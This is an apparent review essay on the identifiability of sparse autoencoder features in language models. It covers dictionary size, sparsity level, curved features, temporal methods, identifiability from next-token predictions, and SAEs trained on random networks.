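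SAE stitching tests whether an SAE's set of features is complete by inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, one at a time, and measuring the change in reconstruction error. Features with no close match in the smaller SAE (a cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to reduce the error, so they supplied missing information. Features with a close match tended to increase the error, because the combined SAE then represented the same information twice, and they worked only as replacements for the features they matched.

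When Leask and colleagues compared the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 features had no close match in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity to the nearest feature in the smaller SAE was only about 0.3. Reconstruction error kept falling up to the largest SAE, from 2.72 to 1.14, so even the second largest was incomplete.

Larger SAEs also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, with two active for a blue square. An SAE with nine features can give each combination its own direction. If colour and shape are perpendicular and have strength one, this again cuts the sparsity penalty from 2 to 1.41. This example has no hierarchy, so spare columns are enough to cause merging. Merging works less well when the strengths of colour and shape vary separately, because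 a single direction fixes the ratio between them.

To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" described each of the 49,152 directions using an average of four out of 2,304 new ones. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o mini picked that feature's description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

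The parts also resembled the features of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. This supports the idea that large SAEs combine the features of small ones, but it doesn't prove that the network represents "Einstein" as a combination of these parts. Related concepts may have similar directions, and a meta-SAE would then find shared components even if each concept were a separate feature. The decomposition also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

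Leask and colleagues conclude that no single SAE size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. They recommend choosing the size to suit the task, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist at all. They tested two language models and no very large SAEs. Their evidence that SAEs are incomplete is stronger than their evidence that SAE features aren't atomic, because stitching measures incompleteness directly, while the evidence about atomicity depends on another SAE.

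### The wrong number of active features

The number of active features affects what a sparse autoencoder finds, as does the size of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied what happens when L0, the average number of active features per token, is too low or too high in *Sparse but Wrong*. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between sparser codes and better reconstruction.

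When two perpendicular features sometimes occur together, an SAE that has no offset and can use only one feature per token can lower its total squared error by learning a wrong direction for one of them. If both features have strength one and the SAE's direction for the second is tilted towards the first by a small angle θ, the squared error falls from 1 to 1 − sin 2θ on tokens with both features and rises from 0 to sin² θ on tokens with only the second. At one degree, the fall is about 0.035 and the rise about 0.0003, so the tilt lowers total error unless tokens with both features are more than 100 times rarer than tokens with only the second. Even then, a smaller tilt would lower it.

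Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove more generally that, in their model, the true dictionary is not a local minimum when L0 is too low. In one experiment, they started an SAE at the true dictionary but set L0 to 1.8 instead of the correct value of 2, and training moved the SAE away from the true dictionary. Its directions for features that tended to occur together took on parts of each other, and its directions for features that tended to exclude each other took on negative parts of each other.

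A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. The SAE recovered all 50 features when L0 was 11. When L0 was 5, every learned direction was a mixture of features, but many directions were still correct when L0 was 18. The SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. An analyst who compared SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, as is common, would therefore have rejected the true features.

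The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so choosing an SAE's L0 requires an indirect measure. In synthetic data, the average absolute cosine similarity between feature directions was lowest when the SAE's L0 was correct, because an SAE with the wrong L0 mixes features and makes their directions overlap. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Simple classifiers built from a few SAE features also worked best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

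This is moderately good evidence that a low L0 damages real SAEs, but not that an L0 of 200 is correct. On one Gemma layer, the overlap measure stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. The right threshold may also differ between features, so the same L0 can be too high for some and too low for others. In the earlier tests of first-letter features, Gemma Scope SAEs did best with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second.

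Choosing L0 by agreement between runs could worsen feature mixing, because a setting that makes SAEs agree may also make them all mix features in the same way. In Song and colleagues' experiments, TopK SAEs agreed most at the smallest k tested.

### Features that form curves

Some features may not be single directions. Leask and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. A circle lies in a two-dimensional plane, but its points give no reason to choose one pair of axes over another.

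Suppose that the data fill a circle of radius one, and that an SAE has m evenly spaced directions in its plane. Each point has an exact code that uses the two nearest directions. The average cost of these codes is

tan(π/m) / (π/m)

| Directions | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 |
| 8 | 1.05 |
| 24 | 1.006 |

The loss keeps falling towards 1 as m grows, so the data don't determine a correct number of features. Rotating all the directions by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged, so the data determine only the plane, not the directions within it.

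*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports the same behaviour in trained ReLU SAEs. As the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24, the SAEs covered the circle with shorter arcs, one per feature, and their loss fell slightly. An analyst might label each arc as a separate concept without noticing that the arcs form a circle.

A sparse dictionary can represent a curve in two ways, according to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). A fixed group of features can span the space that contains the curve, or many features can act as landmarks along it. In either case, no single feature represents the whole curve, so the analyst has to recognise which features belong together.

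### Assumptions built into the encoder

Each SAE design adds its own assumptions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives them from the region of activation space in which each feature is active. In a ReLU SAE, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a feature can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. The same is true of JumpReLU, a variant with a learned threshold for each feature. A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest features for each token. Whether a feature is active therefore depends on the other features, which gives more flexible regions bounded by angles. But every token gets the same number of active features, so TopK suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

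One experiment tested sparse autoencoders on clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. Only the clusters far from the origin were linearly separable. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features identified a separable cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on an inseparable one.

A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with the clusters varying along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. No single k suited all five, because a k large enough for the 126-dimensional cluster would activate far more features than necessary for the 6-dimensional one.

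Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE without either restriction, called SpaDE. Each feature has a prototype, a point in activation space, and features whose prototypes are close to the activation vector get larger coefficients. The coefficients are nonnegative and sum to one, but how many are nonzero can vary. SpaDE identified both kinds of cluster perfectly. On activations from the image model DINOv2, its best features also matched the ten image classes better than the best features of the other designs did.

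These tests suit SpaDE because the concepts are mutually exclusive clusters, whereas the sparse linear model allows many features to be active together. Matching human labels for image classes also doesn't show that the network uses those classes as its features. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to mutually exclusive concepts and don't claim that SpaDE is the best design in general.

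### Choosing better assumptions

Hindupur and colleagues see these failures as a reason to match the SAE to the structure of the data, not to give up on decomposition. This is reasonable because every uniqueness theorem depends on assumptions, and failure under one set doesn't rule out success under another.

Chanin and colleagues suggest hierarchical sparse coding as a possible remedy for absorption, and the elephant example shows how this different assumption can help. In one simple version, the penalty is the second coefficient plus the larger of the two. The penalty for an elephant token is still 2 with the true dictionary, but 2.83 with the absorbed one. For other animals it is still 1 with both, so the true dictionary now has the lower loss.

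However, this penalty requires the analyst to know which features form a hierarchy. Its effect also depends on how strong those features are. If "animal" is stronger than "elephant" on elephant tokens, tilting b slightly towards a lowers the loss again, and some absorption returns.

Other SAE designs require similar knowledge. An SAE for curves has to group the right features, and SpaDE works only if distance separates the concepts. Reconstruction error is a poor guide to which assumption is right. The absorbed dictionary reconstructs every animal perfectly, and when L0 is too low, the true dictionary has a larger error than an incorrect one.

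## What do token order and the network's outputs add?

The order of the tokens and the predictions the network makes from its activations might also help an analyst choose between dictionaries.

### Time structure in language model activations

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between activation vectors and the vectors 5 to 20 tokens earlier in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The vectors were strongly correlated with their recent context, so keeping the tokens in order preserves information that shuffling discards. But the similarity at a given lag changed with the position in the text, so the activations are not stationary, meaning that their statistics differ between positions.

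Lubana and colleagues also found that, with 500 tokens of context, up to 80% of the variance in a vector lies in the space spanned by the vectors before it. Some of this overlap would remain without any time structure. Gemma's activation space has 2,304 dimensions, and 500 vectors span at most 22% of them. Those vectors would capture about 22% of the variance if every direction had the same variance, and more if a few directions dominated. The calculation also fits the combination of earlier vectors to the current one, so it doesn't show that anyone could predict 80% of the variance in advance.

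A third measurement concerned the number of directions in use. At each position, Lubana and colleagues took vectors from many texts, scaled them to length one and computed

1 / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²)

where λᵢ is the share of the total squared length along the ith principal axis. The result is k if the vectors use k perpendicular directions equally. It rose steadily with position, but stayed almost constant when they shuffled the tokens within each text. They conclude that a vector later in a text takes more concepts to explain, and that a fixed sparsity level is therefore a poor fit.

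This measurement counts the directions in use across all the texts, not the features active in one vector, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose every vector had a single active feature, drawn from 10 possibilities early in a text and from 100 later. The measurement would rise from 10 to 100, while the number of active features per vector stayed at one.

### Would lagged covariances work on text?

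AMUSE and SOBI find feature directions from lagged covariances. Their standard theory requires stationary sources as well as some dependence between neighbouring tokens, but language model activations don't provide stationary sources.

This is the least serious problem. Suppose the dictionary D is the same at every position and different features are uncorrelated at every pair of positions. The covariance between the vectors at positions s and t is then DΛDᵀ, where Λ is diagonal but depends on s and t. Averaging over positions preserves this form, so SOBI could still find the directions if the averaged autocorrelations differ between features. Changes in variance could help, because an analyst could use token positions as block labels. The method would fail if the dictionary changed with position, and the measurements above can't rule that out.

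Correlated features are a much bigger obstacle. Features such as "animal" and "dog" are correlated at the same token, and the network probably creates other correlations across tokens. Language models copy information forward, so a model with a feature for "this token is a comma" may also have one for "the previous token was a comma". The second feature is a delayed copy of the first, so AMUSE would mix the two.

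Even weak correlations between features across tokens can cause large errors in the recovered directions. For example, suppose two features are uncorrelated at the same token and have lag-one autocorrelations of 0.5 and 0.3. If the symmetrised covariance between them at lag one is 0.1, the whitened lagged covariance has 0.5 and 0.3 on its diagonal and 0.1 off it. Its eigenvectors are 22.5 degrees from the true directions.

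SOBI also works only if the features have different autocorrelations. A long-lasting feature and a brief one do, but most words rarely recur within a few tokens, so features tied to single words probably all have autocorrelations near zero at short lags. SOBI would struggle to separate these features from one another. Even if 768 autocorrelations were evenly spaced between 0 and 1, neighbouring values would differ by only 0.0013. Reducing the sampling error to a tenth of that gap would take about 59 million independent observations.

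AMUSE and SOBI return at most n directions in n dimensions. The uniqueness result for more real-valued sources than dimensions assumes at least as many lags as sources. GPT-2's context holds at most 1,024 tokens, which allows only 1,023 nonzero lags, too few for 4,096 features. Because the activations are not stationary, an analyst could instead compute a separate covariance for every pair of positions. That would give more than half a million matrices, but each text would contribute only one observation to each matrix.

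### Temporal Feature Analysis

The standard SAE objective is a sum with one term per token, so reordering the tokens doesn't change it. Researchers who want SAEs to use token order have kept the sparse dictionary but made training favor certain patterns over time.

Lubana and colleagues prove an equivalent statement in Bayesian terms. Minimising the objective amounts to finding the most probable codes under a prior proportional to

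exp(−λR(z₁)) × exp(−λR(z₂)) × … × exp(−λR(z_T))

where R is the sparsity penalty and T is the number of tokens. This product form makes the codes independent over time, with the same distribution at every position. The proof needs little more than the fact that the penalties add up. It concerns the prior, so an SAE's actual codes can still be correlated over time, since they are computed from correlated activation vectors. Training simply doesn't favour such correlations.

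Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into a part that is predictable from context and a part that is new. It works in four steps:

1. Encode the current vector and all earlier ones using the transpose of the dictionary and a ReLU.
2. Use an attention layer to form a weighted combination of the earlier codes. This is the predictable code, z_p.
3. Subtract Dz_p from the current vector and encode the remainder with a TopK-style SAE. This gives the novel code, z_n.
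4. Reconstruct the vector as D(z_p + z_n).

The method requires only the novel code to be sparse and treats only that code as independent over time. The current vector helps set the attention weights in the second step, so the "predictable" part is not a true forecast.

On web text, the method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma's activations, about the same as a TopK SAE (78%). The predictable part alone explained 17% and the novel part alone 66%. Lubana and colleagues separated the activations into slow and fast components and compared each with the codes, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow component, while standard SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37. In 50 synthetic stories with labelled events, predictable codes were much more alike within an event than between events. Standard SAE codes had low similarity even within an event.

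This is good evidence that the method captures slow structure that ordinary SAE codes represent poorly, but it isn't evidence that the split is unique. The two codes share a dictionary, and the reconstruction depends only on their sum, so only the attention layer and the sparsity limit determine which code represents what. Lubana and colleagues found that the two codes competed during training. In Llama models, the novel code often took over completely until the team changed the sparsity rule from TopK to BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features across a batch.

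### Temporal SAEs

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) assumes that high-level features, such as the topic of a passage, persist from one token to the next, while low-level features, such as a part of speech, change from token to token. Its SAE reserves 20% of its features for the high-level group. Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction error from this group alone, the reconstruction error from all features, and a contrastive term.

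The contrastive term compares pairs of neighbouring tokens from N different texts. Let hᵢ be the high-level code of a token in text i and hᵢ′ the code of the token before it, and let s be cosine similarity. For each text, the term includes

−log [exp(s(hᵢ, hᵢ′)) / (exp(s(hᵢ, h₁′)) + … + exp(s(hᵢ, h_N′)))]

and a matching expression with the roles of the two tokens reversed. It is small when neighbouring tokens have similar codes and tokens from different texts do not. Simply penalising change would favour a code that never changes at all. The contrastive term prevents this. With two texts, a constant code gives log 2 = 0.69, whereas codes that match within each text and are perpendicular between texts give 0.31.

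On Gemma 2 2B, temporal SAEs explained 75% of the variance, the same as Matryoshka SAEs and one point less than BatchTopK SAEs. The temporal SAEs' high-level features changed less abruptly between tokens. Simple classifiers trained on their codes were better at identifying the subject of an exam question and which question a token came from, and were no worse or only slightly worse at identifying parts of speech. Automatic descriptions of the temporal SAEs' features scored no better than those for the other designs.

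The results depended on the time scale the researchers chose. In a test on Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a randomly chosen earlier token instead of its immediate neighbour. Accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11, but accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. Different assumptions about persistence therefore lead to different features, and the activations alone don't establish which assumption is right.

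Neither Temporal Feature Analysis nor temporal SAEs have a uniqueness theorem. Both add a useful bias, but the contrastive term in temporal SAEs can't determine individual directions, because applying the same rotation to all the high-level codes leaves every cosine similarity, and therefore the term, unchanged. The term can help separate lasting features from brief ones, but sparsity and nonnegativity must determine the directions among the lasting ones. SOBI could, in principle, separate a feature that lasts for ten tokens from one that lasts for a hundred by using that difference in duration.

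Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) also aim for a theoretical guarantee in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*. They extend SAEs with a causal model in which concepts can influence one another at the same token and at later tokens, and present this framework as identifiable. Allowing these influences is much more realistic for language than assuming uncorrelated sources, as SOBI does. Any such guarantee still depends on whether the causal model describes the activations correctly.

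### What next-token predictions determine

A network's predictions still provide information after shuffling, because each final-layer activation vector has its own prediction. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that these predictions determine the final-layer activations up to an invertible linear map.

Let x(s) be the final activation vector for a text s, and let g(y) be the vector that the network uses to score y as the next token. The predicted probability of y is

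p(y | s) = exp(x(s)ᵀg(y)) / Σᵥ exp(x(s)ᵀg(v))

where the sum covers every token v in the vocabulary. The proof compares two networks that make identical predictions and have the same number of dimensions:

1. For any two tokens a and b, the denominators cancel in the ratio of their probabilities. Taking logarithms gives log p(a | s) − log p(b | s) = x(s)ᵀ(g(a) − g(b)).
2. The second network gives the same value, so x(s)ᵀ(g(a) − g(b)) = x′(s)ᵀ(g′(a) − g′(b)).
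3. Choose n pairs of tokens and put the differences g(a) − g(b) in the columns of a matrix G, and those for the second network in G′. Then Gᵀx(s) = G′ᵀx′(s).
4. If both matrices are invertible, x′(s) = Ax(s), where A = (G′ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀ is the same for every text.

The assumption in the last step is called the diversity condition. It requires enough tokens with sufficiently varied vectors, which is easy to satisfy when a vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the activation space has 768 dimensions.

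No further analysis of the predictions could narrow down A. Replacing every x(s) with Ax(s) and every g(y) with (Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y) leaves every inner product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged.

If x = Dz in the first network, then x′ = ADz in the second, so the codes are the same but the dictionaries are D and AD. Because A is invertible, it preserves the spark condition, and sparse codes that are unique in one network are also unique in the other. But A may not preserve angles. The directions for "cat" and "car" could be perpendicular in one network and ten degrees apart in another that makes the same predictions.

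The theorem also doesn't determine which dictionary to use for a single network, because the predictions are the same however x is written as a sum. For example, replacing "cat" and "car" with their sum and difference leaves every vector and every prediction unchanged, so choosing a dictionary still requires assumptions about the codes.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the two networks to have different numbers of dimensions. The linear relationship then holds only for the parts of the activations that affect the predictions. The other parts can differ in any way, even nonlinearly. An SAE would still be trained to reconstruct those parts, because its training loss doesn't depend on whether they affect the output.

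Marconato and colleagues also showed that some linear properties hold either in every network with the same predictions or in none. For example, the difference between the output vectors for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest", within the part that affects predictions. The two differences are parallel exactly when the log-ratio of the probabilities of "easy" and "easiest" is a fixed multiple of the log-ratio for "lucky" and "luckiest" in every context. This condition depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't matter which equivalent network an analyst studies.

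### Approximate predictions and earlier layers

Real networks only approximate the true distribution of text, and good approximations can have very different activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that activations can differ this much even when the networks' predictions are close in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

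In their construction, both networks give nearly all the probability to the same token for each input, but they arrange the tokens' vectors differently. Lengthening the vectors raises that token's probability further, so the divergence between the networks' predictions shrinks towards zero even though no linear map relates their activations. Roeder and colleagues' proof uses the ratios between the probabilities of all tokens, but errors in the ratios for very unlikely tokens barely affect the divergence. Nielsen and colleagues found substantial differences between the activations of some image classifiers with similarly good performance. They also defined a stricter distance between predictions that guarantees similar activations when it is small.

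SAEs often use middle layers, where the path to the output is nonlinear. In their work on statistical and structural identifiability, Nelson and colleagues proved a result that covers these layers. If two trained networks compute the same outputs, their activations at an earlier layer match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, plus an error proportional to

√(2L + L²)

Here 1 + L is the limit on how much the later layers can stretch or compress small distances. The error is zero if those layers preserve distances exactly, but the limit is hard to measure in a real network.

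They also compared two separately trained Pythia-160M models, measuring the average error relative to the width of the cloud of activations. The best matching of coordinates left an error of 21.9%. The best rigid map reduced it to 15.0% and the best linear map to 13.1%. ICA, which found its directions without using the pairing between the two models' activations, reduced the error to 20.2%, achieving about a quarter of the rigid map's improvement. The non-Gaussian shape of the activations therefore helps somewhat to align the two models, but much of the difference remains.

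### Concepts behind the predictions

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, connect final-layer activations to the concepts behind a text. In their model, unobserved discrete concepts generate both the text so far and the next token. The concepts can depend on one another in any way, so "dog" can imply "animal". Let c₁, …, c_ℓ be all the possible combinations of concept values. Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a network that predicts the next token perfectly has activations of the form

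x(s) ≈ A[log p(c₁ | s), …, log p(c_ℓ | s)]ᵀ + b

Each activation vector is then approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concept combinations, given the text.

Among other conditions, the token vectors must be diverse, and the text and next token together must almost determine the concepts. Different next tokens must also imply nearly the same distribution over concepts, which keeps the approximation error small. But A is built from the differences between those distributions, so this condition also shrinks the term that carries the concepts. The error may therefore still not be small relative to that term.

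The theorem helps explain why concepts might have a linear representation, but it doesn't support the assumption that codes are sparse, because a log-probability is zero only when a combination is certain. There are also far too many combinations to recover separately, since even 20 yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576. Finally, A is unknown, and for any invertible matrix B, replacing A with AB⁻¹ and multiplying the log-probabilities by B gives an equally good fit.

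Liu and colleagues therefore used labelled examples to find directions. For each of 27 concepts, they trained a linear classifier on word pairs that differ only in that concept, such as "man" and "woman". Then they looked for the SAE feature that best matched each classifier's probabilities. Across four SAE designs trained on Pythia models, the average correlations were all below 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that SAEs recover these concepts only partially. But the researchers chose the concepts in advance, so the classifiers may not have found the network's own features.

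### SAEs on random networks

Even a unique dictionary may not describe how a network uses its activations. Two networks could have identical activations at one layer, while the later layers of only one use the direction d₂. No analysis of that layer's activations alone could reveal this difference.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) give a more practical warning in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. To score automatic descriptions of the features, they had a language model use each description to judge whether marked words in other texts activated the feature.

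In many settings, especially with the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores. Several measures of reconstruction were similar too. Scores were close to chance in a control where every token received a new random vector each time it appeared. The test could therefore detect a complete lack of consistent structure, but it couldn't reliably distinguish learned structure from structure already in the text.

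A dictionary can be uniquely recoverable even if training contributed nothing to it. In a Pythia model with random embeddings, each activation vector before the first layer is the embedding of its token, a fixed vector for that token. It therefore has an exact 1-sparse code in a dictionary with one direction per token. Random embeddings are almost never parallel, so Hillar and Sommer's theorem implies that the data uniquely determine this dictionary, which is just a list of the vocabulary. Heap and colleagues show with a small simulation that random later layers could plausibly preserve some of this structure, but they leave open whether random networks mainly preserve the sparsity of their input or add to it.

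One could reply that a random network still transforms its input, and that an SAE may describe the result accurately. On this view, the experiment undermines the evaluation scores as evidence of learned features, but not the SAE as a way of describing activations. This is a fair defence, but anyone who accepts it can no longer infer from a feature's interpretability that the network learned it.

A stronger reply is that other measurements do differ between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models this spread increased with depth, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract features. In random models it was generally lower and didn't increase, so most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The spread is only a rough guide to abstraction, because a meaningless feature that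 responds to many unrelated tokens would also score highly.

Heap and colleagues also point to two earlier studies, of one-layer language models and chess-playing models, in which SAEs clearly distinguished trained networks from random ones. Agreement between runs can also help distinguish them, as it did in Gerasimov and colleagues' test on a random GPT-2.

These comparisons can show that an SAE has captured something the network learned, but showing that the network uses each feature requires interventions. Random networks make a poor baseline for interventions because their predictions are bad whatever the researcher changes.
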